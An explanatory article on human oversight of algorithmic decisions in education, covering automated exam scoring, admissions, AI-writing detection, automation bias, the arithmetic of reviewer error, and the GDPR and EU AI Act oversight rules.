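# Human judgement over algorithmic decisions in education, and the competences meant to stay human

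## Algorithmic decisions in education and the human role in them

An algorithmic decision in education is a decision about a student or applicant based wholly or partly on a computed score, label or recommendation. Schools, universities and exam bodies make such decisions when they mark written work, admit and place students, and look for cheating, physical danger or pupils who may drop out. Many are high-stakes, meaning that they have lasting effects on the student, such as an exam grade, a university place or a misconduct finding. Under most rules and guidelines on the subject, a person must keep the final judgement, but that person's role varies a lot. Some people read every case, some monitor the system as a whole, and some step in only after a complaint.

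### What the software produces and who acts on it

Texas has documented in unusual detail how it marks STAAR, its state test for third grade through high school. Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has given the first score to every written answer in English. The engine imitates the marks people gave to earlier answers. In spring 2024 it scored 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. About 72% kept the engine's score, and the other 28% went to human scorers, whose scores were final.

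An answer reaches a person in one of three ways. The agency selects about 10% of answers at random. The engine attaches a "condition code" to answers with unusual features, such as words that were not in its training answers, and several of these codes send the answer to a person. The engine also computes a confidence value, which estimates how likely its score is to match a human one, and the tenth of answers with the lowest values go to people. An essay of fewer than nine words gets a zero without human review.

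A student who fails may have to take a remedial class, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so a mark can lead to a placement decision that a school carries out. Less is at stake in classroom marking. One engineering teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) treats the AI's feedback as a first pass, then reviews it and decides the grade.

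Virginia Tech used to have two people score each admission essay. Under the process described in its *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model score the essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make the final decisions. The university was still testing the technology in November 2026, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). By then, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had stopped scoring essays automatically because applicants' use of AI writing tools had made the scores less useful. Syracuse University uses AI to put grades on a common scale and draft a short summary of each applicant's file, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. A summary is harder to check than a score because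 a reader must go back to the file to see what it left out.

Software that predicts drop-out is usually called an early-warning system. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023 for pupils in grades 6 to 9. It gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, where 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. It also sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* offered the score to school staff as "a starting point for inquiry". How staff then used the scores is mostly unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did.

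Nevada uses a similar prediction to allocate school funding. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "GRAD score" that a machine-learning program computes from about 70 data points per student. Students in the lowest fifth count as at risk, and in fiscal year 2025 each one who qualified for this funding brought the local district an extra $3,294. A statewide calculation determines who is at risk, so no teacher reviews individual cases. Districts in several other states use the same score to identify students for personal attention, according to Education Week (2024). Staff in those districts can look at the student and disagree with the score.

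An AI detection report estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and instructors use it to identify suspected cheating. Turnitin's version, described in *Using the AI Writing Report*, gives a percentage and highlights the suspect sentences. It shows no figure between 1% and 19%, where the company found more false positives, and Turnitin tells instructors not to treat the report as the sole basis for action against a student. At Washington State University, where instructors bring cases and a hearing board decides them, some instructors did so anyway. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, reports that 33% of the board's AI cases from 2023 to 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. Davis also calculates that, with 148,547 assessments run through the detector in one term, a false-positive rate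 of even 1% would mean nearly 1,500 wrong flags. The actual number would be slightly lower because the rate applies only to work that students wrote themselves.

People have much less time to review an algorithm's output when it may signal danger. Baltimore County's schools use software that searches images from their security cameras for guns and sends any suspect image to safety professionals in the district's central office. They look at the image and either confirm the alert, which brings in the police, or cancel it.

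### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

Human oversight covers any arrangement that lets people notice, question, correct or stop an algorithm's output, even after it has taken effect. A human in the loop is a stricter arrangement in which no output takes effect until a person has approved or changed it. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* describes this as the AI pausing at each critical step, such as issuing a grade, until a teacher or administrator gives explicit approval.

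Having a person approve every algorithmic decision takes a lot of work, and few people think every decision needs it. Inria's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), a training sheet that draws on a 2020 European Commission report, recommends human approval where a wrong decision could do severe harm, as in marking a high-stakes exam or diagnosing a learning disability. When a learning platform picks a pupil's next exercise, the teacher only needs to keep an overview, which the sheet calls being "over the loop". Where harm is both unlikely and slight, the teacher can stay out. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human-on-the-loop" for the person who monitors and steps in, and "human-in-command" for authority over the system's objectives. Washington State used that wider authority when it cancelled its detector, which did more than reviewing individual reports could have.

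A person who only hears appeals is in a weaker position, because they see only the cases somebody chose to contest. In Texas, a parent or district can request a human rescore for $50, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. The Dallas Morning News found that about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, under 1%, had been submitted for rescoring by the end of July 2025. Nobody pays to contest a score that is too high, and a principal whose pupils mostly come from low-income families thought their parents were unlikely to risk the $50 to contest a low one.

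Texas uses all of these arrangements at once. People score about a quarter of the answers, and staff compare human and engine scores daily during the scoring period, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). If the engine stops matching human scores well enough, the agency pauses it, reprograms it and rescores the affected answers, a representative told The Austin Chronicle. Texas therefore has a human in the loop for some answers, but for most it has only monitoring and a right of appeal that costs money.

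### The power to override and the means to use it

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the algorithm's output. An institution's policy can grant the power to override, but reviewers need more than permission to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that an overseer must meet: causal power (the person can change the outcome), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the case and the system), self-control, and fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical factors, including how often the person must intervene, how much effort each intervention takes and the consequences of delay.

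Time is the easiest condition of human oversight to underestimate. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded tests. Most began by marking every test themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, which is a sensible way to find errors but saves no work. On reflection, they found it more achievable to check only some of the tests. An institution that bought the software to cut its marking costs will usually have decided in advance to do the same. Texas officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

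Human review can also fail when someone misses information. On 20 October 2025 the Baltimore County software flagged a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of chips. The timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows that safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. The principal, who had also received the alert, missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer eleven minutes later. Officers arrived and drew their guns on the student. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. Principals had no formal part in the decision, since the district sent them alerts only "for awareness purposes". The principal could still set off a police response after the staff with authority over the alert had correctly cancelled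 it.

### Trusting the output too much or too little

A reviewer who has the authority, time and information to reject a wrong output may still accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other available evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake it produces in a short review of the research. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an instructor files a misconduct case based on a false detection report. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a counsellor never looks at a struggling pupil whom the early-warning system labelled low risk.

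Much of the early evidence comes from aviation and monitoring tasks. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts an experiment in which operators with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than operators with no aid. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

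Anchoring is a different problem, in which the first number people see pulls their own number towards it. It affects careful people too. Suppose a marker would have given an essay 12 out of 20, but first sees that the software gave it 16. She reads the essay attentively, decides that 16 is too generous, and gives it 14. She has checked the evidence and overridden the software, but her mark has still moved two points towards its score. One remedy is independent-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the algorithm's output. Texas goes further and never shows its human scorers the engine's score.

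Reviewers need more than suspicion, because people also reject good advice. Researchers call this disuse or, where the distrust is of algorithms as such, algorithm aversion. False alarms are a common cause. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of several thousand gun alerts required a call to the police, and staff who cancel nearly every alert could easily cancel a real one. The same study population can't be assumed to lean consistently toward trust or distrust. Brookings cites work in which high-school students resisted AI recommendations based on test scores, and an experiment in which teachers let an AI's marking errors stand more often than identical errors attributed to a human.

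The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the algorithm when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The override rate alone does not measure this, because a reviewer who changes 5% of outputs may or may not be changing the ones that are wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

A little algebra makes the trade-off exact. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The share of outputs still wrong after review is

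*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm marks 1,000 scripts with *e* = 8%, so 80 marks are wrong and 920 are right. A reviewer with *c* = 40% checks all of them and corrects 32 of the wrong marks, which leaves 48. With *w* = 3%, the same reviewer also makes about 28 of the right marks wrong. The total is about 76 errors, four fewer than with no review.

Review reduces errors only if *w* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*), which is about 3.5% here. The limit moves with the quality of the algorithm, as these further constructed cases for 1,000 scripts show:

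| *e* | *c* | *w* | Errors before review | Errors after review | Review helps if *w* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 40% | 3% | 80 | 76 | 3.5% |
| 8% | 80% | 3% | 80 | 44 | 7.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 200 | 144 | 10.0% |
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 41 | 0.8% |

In the last row, a reviewer who was useful alongside a mediocre algorithm doubles the number of errors when working with a good one, even though the reviewer is no worse at the job.

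The formula also shows why it can be better to send people only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software can pick out 100 of the 1,000 scripts that contain half of its 80 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those 100, corrects 16 errors and spoils about 2 correct marks. That leaves about 66 errors, fewer than after a review of all 1,000, and the reviewer reads only a tenth as many scripts. This depends on the software identifying its doubtful cases reasonably well, and the 40 errors outside the 100 remain uncorrected.

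The formula makes two important simplifications. It counts all errors equally, though a false accusation of cheating is plainly worse than a missed one-point slip in a quiz. It also assumes that a right answer exists and that somebody knows it. In Dallas, 35% of the 5,420 tests that the district sent for rescoring in 2025 came back with higher marks. That share is not a reliable measure of the engine's errors, because the district chose which tests to send and the state's rules allow a rescored mark to rise or stay the same, but never to fall. Texas judge Scott Brister wrote in a July 2025 opinion that rescoring shows whether the system and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

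Experiments give the cleanest estimates of *c* because researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. They also give *w* if researchers include correct outputs and count how many the reviewers wrongly change. Records from routine use show how often staff override the algorithm, but they give *c* and *w* only where someone later establishes the right answer. Case reports can show how a review went wrong, but not how often reviews go wrong. Surveys and interviews are even weaker evidence for both numbers because reviewers who miss an error do not know they missed it.

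A second question is which abilities should stay with people, regardless of the error counts. Guidelines often name critical thinking, empathy and creativity. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose, through disuse, the skills they need when the automation fails. Her argument links the two questions, since a teacher who has stopped marking may in time catch fewer of the software's mistakes, which would lower *c*.

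## Arguments for and against keeping the decision with a person

An institution could use *e*, *c* and *w* alone to decide whether to have a reviewer if the reviewer's only job were to catch errors. But most people who defend the human role also think a school owes its students decisions by someone who can learn their circumstances, answer for the result and listen to a complaint. Some would think so even if the software never made a mistake.

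A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the arguments. A student needs 40 marks to pass a course, and a scoring engine gives her exam script 38. She had a fever on the day of the exam, but nothing in the script shows it.

### What a person knows and the data leave out

Whether it is fair to fail her depends partly on the fever. The engine has only the script, as any algorithm has only the data somebody chose to record. A tutor could find out about the fever by asking, so a person should have the last word. Green (2021) makes this argument more generally in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Teachers, like judges and social workers, have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual cases. An algorithm helps apply the rules, but it cannot adapt to a case that nobody foresaw.

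The objection to keeping the decision with a person is that expert knowledge often doesn't lead to better decisions. Psychologists have tested this since the 1940s by giving experts and a formula much the same information and comparing their predictions with what later happened. When Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, there were about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but they often just matched the experts, and they won by a substantial margin in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

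The evidence on students also favours formulas, but it is thinner. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared how strongly formulas' and experts' predictions correlated with later results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For college grades, formulas reached 0.58 and experts 0.48. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, formulas reached 0.47 and experts 0.46. This second comparison includes Robyn Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions, in which a formula using test scores, earlier achievement and the quality of the applicant's college correlated 0.40 with later achievement, against 0.19 for the admissions committee's average rating. It also includes a 1964 study in which faculty ratings did better than the formula, at 0.74 against 0.54. These samples are small (23 students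 for Dawes's committee, 38 for the faculty ratings), and all the student studies date from 1943 to 1972.

Why would an expert lose to a formula that uses no more information than she has? Mostly because she is inconsistent. Kuncel and colleagues explain this with the "lens model", which splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Let *P* be how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the recorded data, *G* how closely the judge's usual weighting of those data resembles the best formula, and *K* how consistently she applies her own weighting. *U* stands for anything useful she knows that the formula leaves out. The correlation between her predictions and the outcomes is then

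*GPK* + *U*√(1 − *P*²)√(1 − *K*²).

A hypothetical judge with *G* = 0.9, *P* = 0.6, *K* = 0.7 and no extra knowledge (*U* = 0) would have an accuracy of 0.38. A formula that applied her own weights identically every time would have *K* = 1 and an accuracy of 0.54. To match the formula, she would need a *U* of about 0.28, but Kuncel and colleagues report that *U* is typically zero or very small. Real experts are also less accurate than formulas built from their own past judgements.

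In these terms, the argument from missing circumstances assumes that *U* is large. It isn't large on average, but an average over ordinary cases is a poor guide to rare ones. Meehl allowed for an exception that psychologists call the broken-leg case. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Such a fact decides one case but barely changes a correlation across hundreds. Kuncel and colleagues also find that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it.

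This leaves the tutor a fairly narrow role, which is to find out about the fever and report it. The research does not support letting a tutor adjust every borderline result according to a feeling about the student. It applies better to admissions and early-warning systems, which predict outcomes, than to marking, where no later event shows what an essay was worth.

### How consistent unaided marking is

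Human marking can be unreliable too. According to No More Marking's *The ethics of AI assessment*, a candidate in GCSE English Literature, an exam that pupils in England take at 16, has only a 52% chance of getting the "true" grade from human markers. No More Marking is an assessment company, so it has an interest in how human marking compares with the alternatives.

The figure is also easy to misread because the meaning of "true" is unclear here. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published by England's exams regulator Ofqual, points out that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks. An exam board can treat its most senior examiner's mark as definitive, but that mark is not correct in the way a multiple-choice answer is. Many of the "wrong" grades could therefore come from competent examiners differing by a few marks across a grade boundary. The difference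 still matters to a student given 38, since another competent examiner might have given her 40.

Software can remove some of this variation. An older engine that scores measurable features of the writing gives the same script the same mark every time, though a large language model may not. But an engine trained on human marks can reproduce the markers' biases, so consistent marks may still be unfair.

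People's discretion can introduce bias as well. Green cites several studies in which US judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The effect may differ in size in schools, but a teacher deciding which borderline pupil deserves a second look has the same kind of discretion. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, thinks AI has an advantage here because it is easier to audit than a teacher. An auditor can indeed run thousands of essays through a scoring model and compare the results by group. Johnson and Zhang did roughly this in 2024, in a study that Williamson describes, and their audit exposed a flaw in GPT-4o, which predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score.

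### Someone to answer for the decision

A person should make decisions about grades and cheating, because a wrong decision harms the student and somebody then has to explain it, accept the blame and correct it. Software cannot accept blame or be penalised, so if no person made the decision, the student has nobody to hold responsible.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how keeping the decision with a person can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water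 in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. The operators did make mistakes, but people with far more control over the plant had made those mistakes likely.

An instructor with an AI detection report can end up in the same position. Suppose the report shows 80%, she cannot test the figure, and she brings a case that turns out to be false. Her university and the software company can both cite guidance against relying on the report alone.

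This objection is a reason to match responsibility to control, not to hold nobody answerable. The instructor should answer for what she could have checked, and the university's leaders should answer for buying the detector and for how they told staff to use it. Signing a decision is not enough to make someone the decision-maker. Williamson cites the legal argument that when a person automatically passes on an AI's output, the AI has in effect taken the decision.

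Khan would hold the software to account directly, but *Can AI be Accountable?* gives a discouraging example. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a proprietary algorithm to evaluate its teachers, and the results affected decisions ranging from merit pay to dismissal. About a decade passed before the teachers won in court and the district stopped using it. Even if an algorithm is easy to audit in principle, the people it affects still need access to it and someone they can sue.

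### Reasons and an appeal

One argument for keeping the decision with a person is that only a person can give the real reasons for a mark and hear an appeal. A student who fails can reasonably ask why, and ask someone to reconsider. An honest answer has to give the actual grounds for the mark. A large language model can write a fluent justification for almost any mark, but Williamson warns that the justification need not reflect how the model arrived at the mark. A person can say what she was looking for and change her mind when the student shows her something she missed.

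The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues think it is a double standard to accept an examiner's account of her own mark but demand a complete account from a machine. People cannot observe their own reasoning either, and they work out many of the reasons they give only after deciding.

Williamson sets out two replies. Jocelyn Maclure thinks Zerilli's comparison should be with an institution instead of a single brain. Exam boards, for example, know that individual markers are fallible, so they train them on common scripts, monitor their marking and correct it. Adams adds that shared social norms make human decisions intelligible even when the decision-maker explains them badly.

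Maclure's reply is a good defence of an exam board but a much weaker one of a teacher marking alone late at night. It also gives only limited support for keeping human markers. If human marking is defensible mainly because of the checks around the marker, a board could put many of the same checks around an AI marker. *The ethics of deploying large language models in high stakes automarking* (2025) at least makes the demanding comparison, between AI markers and human examiners in a marking system that works well.

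The argument therefore supports having a person handle appeals more strongly than having a person do the first marking. But as Green notes, a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. The $50 fee in Texas is a small example.

### Being read by a person

Some people object to machine marking even when the mark is right. They see an essay as something one person writes to another. In their view, marking it involves understanding it and responding, and a school that hands marking to software treats the writer as an item to process. In *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, Watkins fears lasting harm to the relationship between teachers and students. Williamson asks what happens to students' writing when they know no person will read it.

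Some classroom evidence fits this view. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a project that developed AI tools with secondary teachers, students questioned the AI's scores, especially when kind comments came with a low grade. Their trust recovered after teachers stepped in to explain. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) found that eleven teachers in a small sample kept AI out of encouragement and emotional support, the clearest agreement on any task. The teachers disagreed about marking. Those who accepted AI marking and explained their conditions wanted a standard to check it against, such as written criteria. Others refused to use it even for quizzes with an answer key, because they expected students to see it as a shortcut or a sign that the teacher did not work hard.

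The argument from respect has a weakness, because a teacher can mark by hand just to look diligent and still mark badly. A student might well prefer the right grade from a machine to the wrong one from someone who cares about her. In a national exam, the marker is a stranger whom the candidate will never meet. No More Marking reports that students want their teachers to read their work, but that one liked the idea of AI feedback because it might pick up things the teacher had not thought of.

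Someone who defends human judgement can accept algorithmic decisions in national exams and still argue that teachers should make the decisions in their own classrooms. A pupil who works for a particular teacher all year has a relationship with that teacher, and software would not gain that relationship by scoring highly on a test of empathy or reasoning. The argument also seems strong for accusations of cheating, because a finding of cheating is a judgement about a student's honesty, and she has good reason to want to face someone who could come to believe her. Legal scholars disagree about how widely the argument applies. Green cites Reuben Binns for the view that justice to an individual requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, and Aziz Huq for doubts about a general right to a human decision. The two positions are compatible if the right covers only some decisions,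 which is probably the sensible conclusion.

### Public trust in grades

A grade is useful to its holder only while universities and employers accept it. Williamson compares qualifications to a currency and describes an implied social contract, in which students take standard exams on the promise that the results will count. Students in England expect trained experts to judge the work they do at 16 and 18. If an exam board replaced those experts with software and confidence fell, even candidates who had been marked correctly would hold a less valuable certificate. This risk is real, since changes to grading during the Covid-19 pandemic, including the use of an algorithm, provoked strong reactions. Exam boards should therefore keep human markers. Ofqual does not allow AI as the sole marker.

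But some of the trust in human marking depends on people not knowing much about it. The 52% figure shocked students and teachers who spoke to No More Marking. If people trust examiners because they overestimate them, the honest course is to tell them so. Attitudes to AI marking may also soften as people use AI for more things.

Williamson doubts that public attitudes will soften automatically. Research finds that acceptance depends on the particular use and its risks, so someone who is happy with an AI tutor may still object to an AI examiner. There could also be good evidence that a system is accurate even though the public can't understand how it works. Candidates who started a course expecting expert markers would have a fair complaint if the exam board changed the terms halfway through. These are strong reasons for a board to change slowly and openly, but they don't show that it could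 never change.

Williamson's paper also makes a less obvious argument that is harder to answer. Examiners in school subjects mark partly by shared values about what good work looks like, and those values change. Software trained on this year's marks would keep applying this year's standard. Even if software marked every history essay, historians and teachers would have to keep deciding what a good one is.

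### Requiring a person everywhere

In May 2023 the US Department of Education made "humans in the loop" the central recommendation of its report on AI. The department wanted educational technology to resemble an electric bike, which multiplies the rider's effort while the rider stays in control, rather than a robot vacuum, which works unattended. Diebold (2023), in *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop*, replied that many useful educational tools should work like the vacuum. An AI tutor that needed an adult present would be no use to a pupil whose parents are out when she does her homework.

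The tutor is a good example, and a tiered rule of the kind Inria recommends would already exempt it. Diebold's other example is weaker, because no rule requiring a person in every decision was involved in the outcome. In 2018 Boston's school system proposed bus routes and start times generated by an algorithm developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The old timetable had given poorer and minority students more than their share of early starts, and the new one spread the desirable times evenly across the major racial groups. The district dropped the plan after a public outcry. This shows that people can reject an algorithm that would have made things fairer, but they were objecting to a policy, as they might with any timetable.

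A blanket rule that a person must review every algorithmic decision takes up reviewers' time. Teachers who have to approve every practice exercise have less attention left for a misconduct case.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green also criticizes rules that require human oversight, but he thinks they let bad systems through, whereas Diebold thinks they block good ones. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require human discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

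According to Green, most research shows that people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions and often override ones they should have accepted. Explanations of the output do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in bad advice. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. It is also odd to ask staff to check an algorithm that their agency usually bought because it predicts better than they do.

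Green concludes that an ineffective safeguard reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that people would otherwise have rejected, and front-line staff take the blame when the tool does harm. He points to circular reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about risk scores in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If a score may never change a decision, there is no reason to use it. Universities that let an AI-generated mark "inform but not determine" a grade have the same problem.

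Green does not want to remove people from decisions, but he wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval for it. How much a person should do then depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in testing. The illustrative examples in the last column are not his.

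| Discretion needed | Algorithm trustworthy | Green's recommendation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Yes | Mostly or only the algorithm | Multiple-choice scoring |
| Low | No | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Short factual answers and an untested engine |
| High | Yes | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Admissions and a well-tested prediction of grades |
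| High | No | Only people | A cheating case and an unreliable detector |

The political point is persuasive, but the empirical one goes too far, because even a mediocre reviewer can be worth having if the algorithm is poor enough. Much of the evidence also comes from courts, police forces and laboratory tasks, and it is mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Williamson cites a review by Laux and colleagues that found ample support for keeping people in the loop.

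Green's remedy, which is to change or stop using an algorithm that ignores something important, also suits some omissions badly. A scoring engine should ignore a student's fever because it is meant to mark the script, so the fever has to be dealt with in a separate procedure.

### What better AI would change

As AI marking improves, the case for a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes weakens, because she has fewer errors to correct and more correct marks that she might wrongly change. In any subject where AI marking becomes more accurate and consistent than examiners' marking, catching mistakes will no longer be a reason to keep human marking.

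One argument for keeping the decision with a person is that a model can't account for circumstances that schools haven't recorded. This argument weakens only to the extent that schools record more. A model with access to a student's medical records could allow for her fever, but many families would refuse that access, and a more capable model would give them no reason to change their minds. Explanations could also improve if researchers learn to trace how a model reached a mark. Public trust could rise or fall.

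Answerability, the claim to a hearing and the value of a teacher's attention do not depend on how accurate the system is. A very accurate system may make the crumple zone worse, since a reviewer who almost never meets an error is less likely to catch the one she is later blamed for. But none of these three considerations requires a person to mark every script. An appeal needs someone with power over the result, who may not have seen the script before the student complained. The teaching relationship needs a teacher who reads some of the student's work, though probably not all of it.

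### The student with the fever

The student with 38 marks can raise two separate questions, and the first is whether 38 is the right mark. She is close enough to the boundary to justify a second reading, but that is because marking is ordinarily uncertain, and a good enough marking engine would remove the uncertainty. The second examiner should not know about her fever. An examiner who finds two more marks out of sympathy makes the mark a worse record of the script, and another sick student who gives the same answers but has a stricter examiner will fail.

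The other question is what difference a student's fever should make. A university can write a rule for the simple cases, such as allowing a resit for anyone with a doctor's note for the day of the exam, and software could apply it. Meehl and Dawes give good grounds for preferring such a rule to a tutor's impression. But a student may have no note because she was too ill to see a doctor, or she may have been well on the day but missed a month of teaching. Someone has to decide whether to believe her and whether to extend the rule to her. Results from earlier students who resat after an illness could help to estimate whether she would have passed in good health, but they could not settle whether the university should pass her on that estimate or ask her to resit.

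The decision to fail a student should stay with a person however good the software becomes, but that person needs the information and authority to change the result. An exams officer who confirms 500 grades in an afternoon, sees only the scores and cannot grant a resit will not learn that a student sat the exam with a fever, yet will be held responsible if she complains. A panel that hears her account, can order a resit and has to give its reasons would do much better. It would still miss students who do not know they can ask for a hearing, so the university should contact everyone just below the pass mark and ask whether anything went wrong on the day.

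## What laws and regulators require of human oversight in education

An exams officer who confirms 500 grades in an afternoon is nominally a human decision-maker, but whether the law would accept her as one depends on the country, and often on questions that courts have not settled. Laws and official guidance are good evidence of what legislators and regulators want from human oversight, but not of whether schools and exam boards provide it. Hardly any of them require an institution to check whether its reviewers catch errors.

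### Solely automated decisions under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers exam marking. In *Nowak* (2017), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give university admission as an example of a significant effect.

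The right has three exceptions. An institution may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them.

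Stricter conditions apply to health data. Software could grant resits based on doctors' notes, without a person involved, only with the student's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The main difficulty is the word "solely". Under the authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, a signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. Human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The exams officer does not meet this standard, because she sees only the scores and cannot grant a resit. But the guidelines do not bind courts. They also set no standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch, so someone with full authority and the whole file could satisfy them and still miss most of the algorithm's mistakes.

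In December 2023 the Court of Justice dealt with a related way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy against SCHUFA, which had formally decided nothing, and could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

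The ruling could matter to a company that sells admission scores to universities. If a university nearly always follows the scores, an applicant can argue that the company has made an automated decision about her, even if someone at the university signs the letter. How the ruling applies is less clear when a university runs the software itself, since the same institution then produces the score and acts on it. The question would probably again be whether the human involvement was only a token gesture.

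SCHUFA comes closer than the rest of EU law to testing what reviewers actually do, because it makes the bank's habits relevant. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. That is in effect a low override rate, which could mean either that the bank's staff had stopped thinking or that the score was very good, and the ruling's phrase "draws strongly" covers both.

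### The AI Act's education provisions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software more directly. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists four such uses in education and vocational training. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Act.

| High-risk use | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Determining admission, or assigning people to institutions | Scoring of application essays |
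| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a person's learning | An engine that marks exam answers |
| Assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access | Software that recommends a remedial class |
| Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | AI invigilation of an online exam |

The list does not name early-warning systems. They may fall under the second or third use if the prediction affects what a pupil is taught, but a score that only prompts a conversation with a counsellor is harder to classify. An AI detection report on a homework essay is also harder to classify, because the fourth use is limited to tests. The Act bans software that infers pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

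Some systems whose use is on the list are not classed as high-risk, because they do not materially influence a decision. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that reviews a teacher's past marking and flags grades that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals, as software that predicts how a particular pupil will perform usually does.

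Article 14 deals with human oversight. The company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output;
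- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

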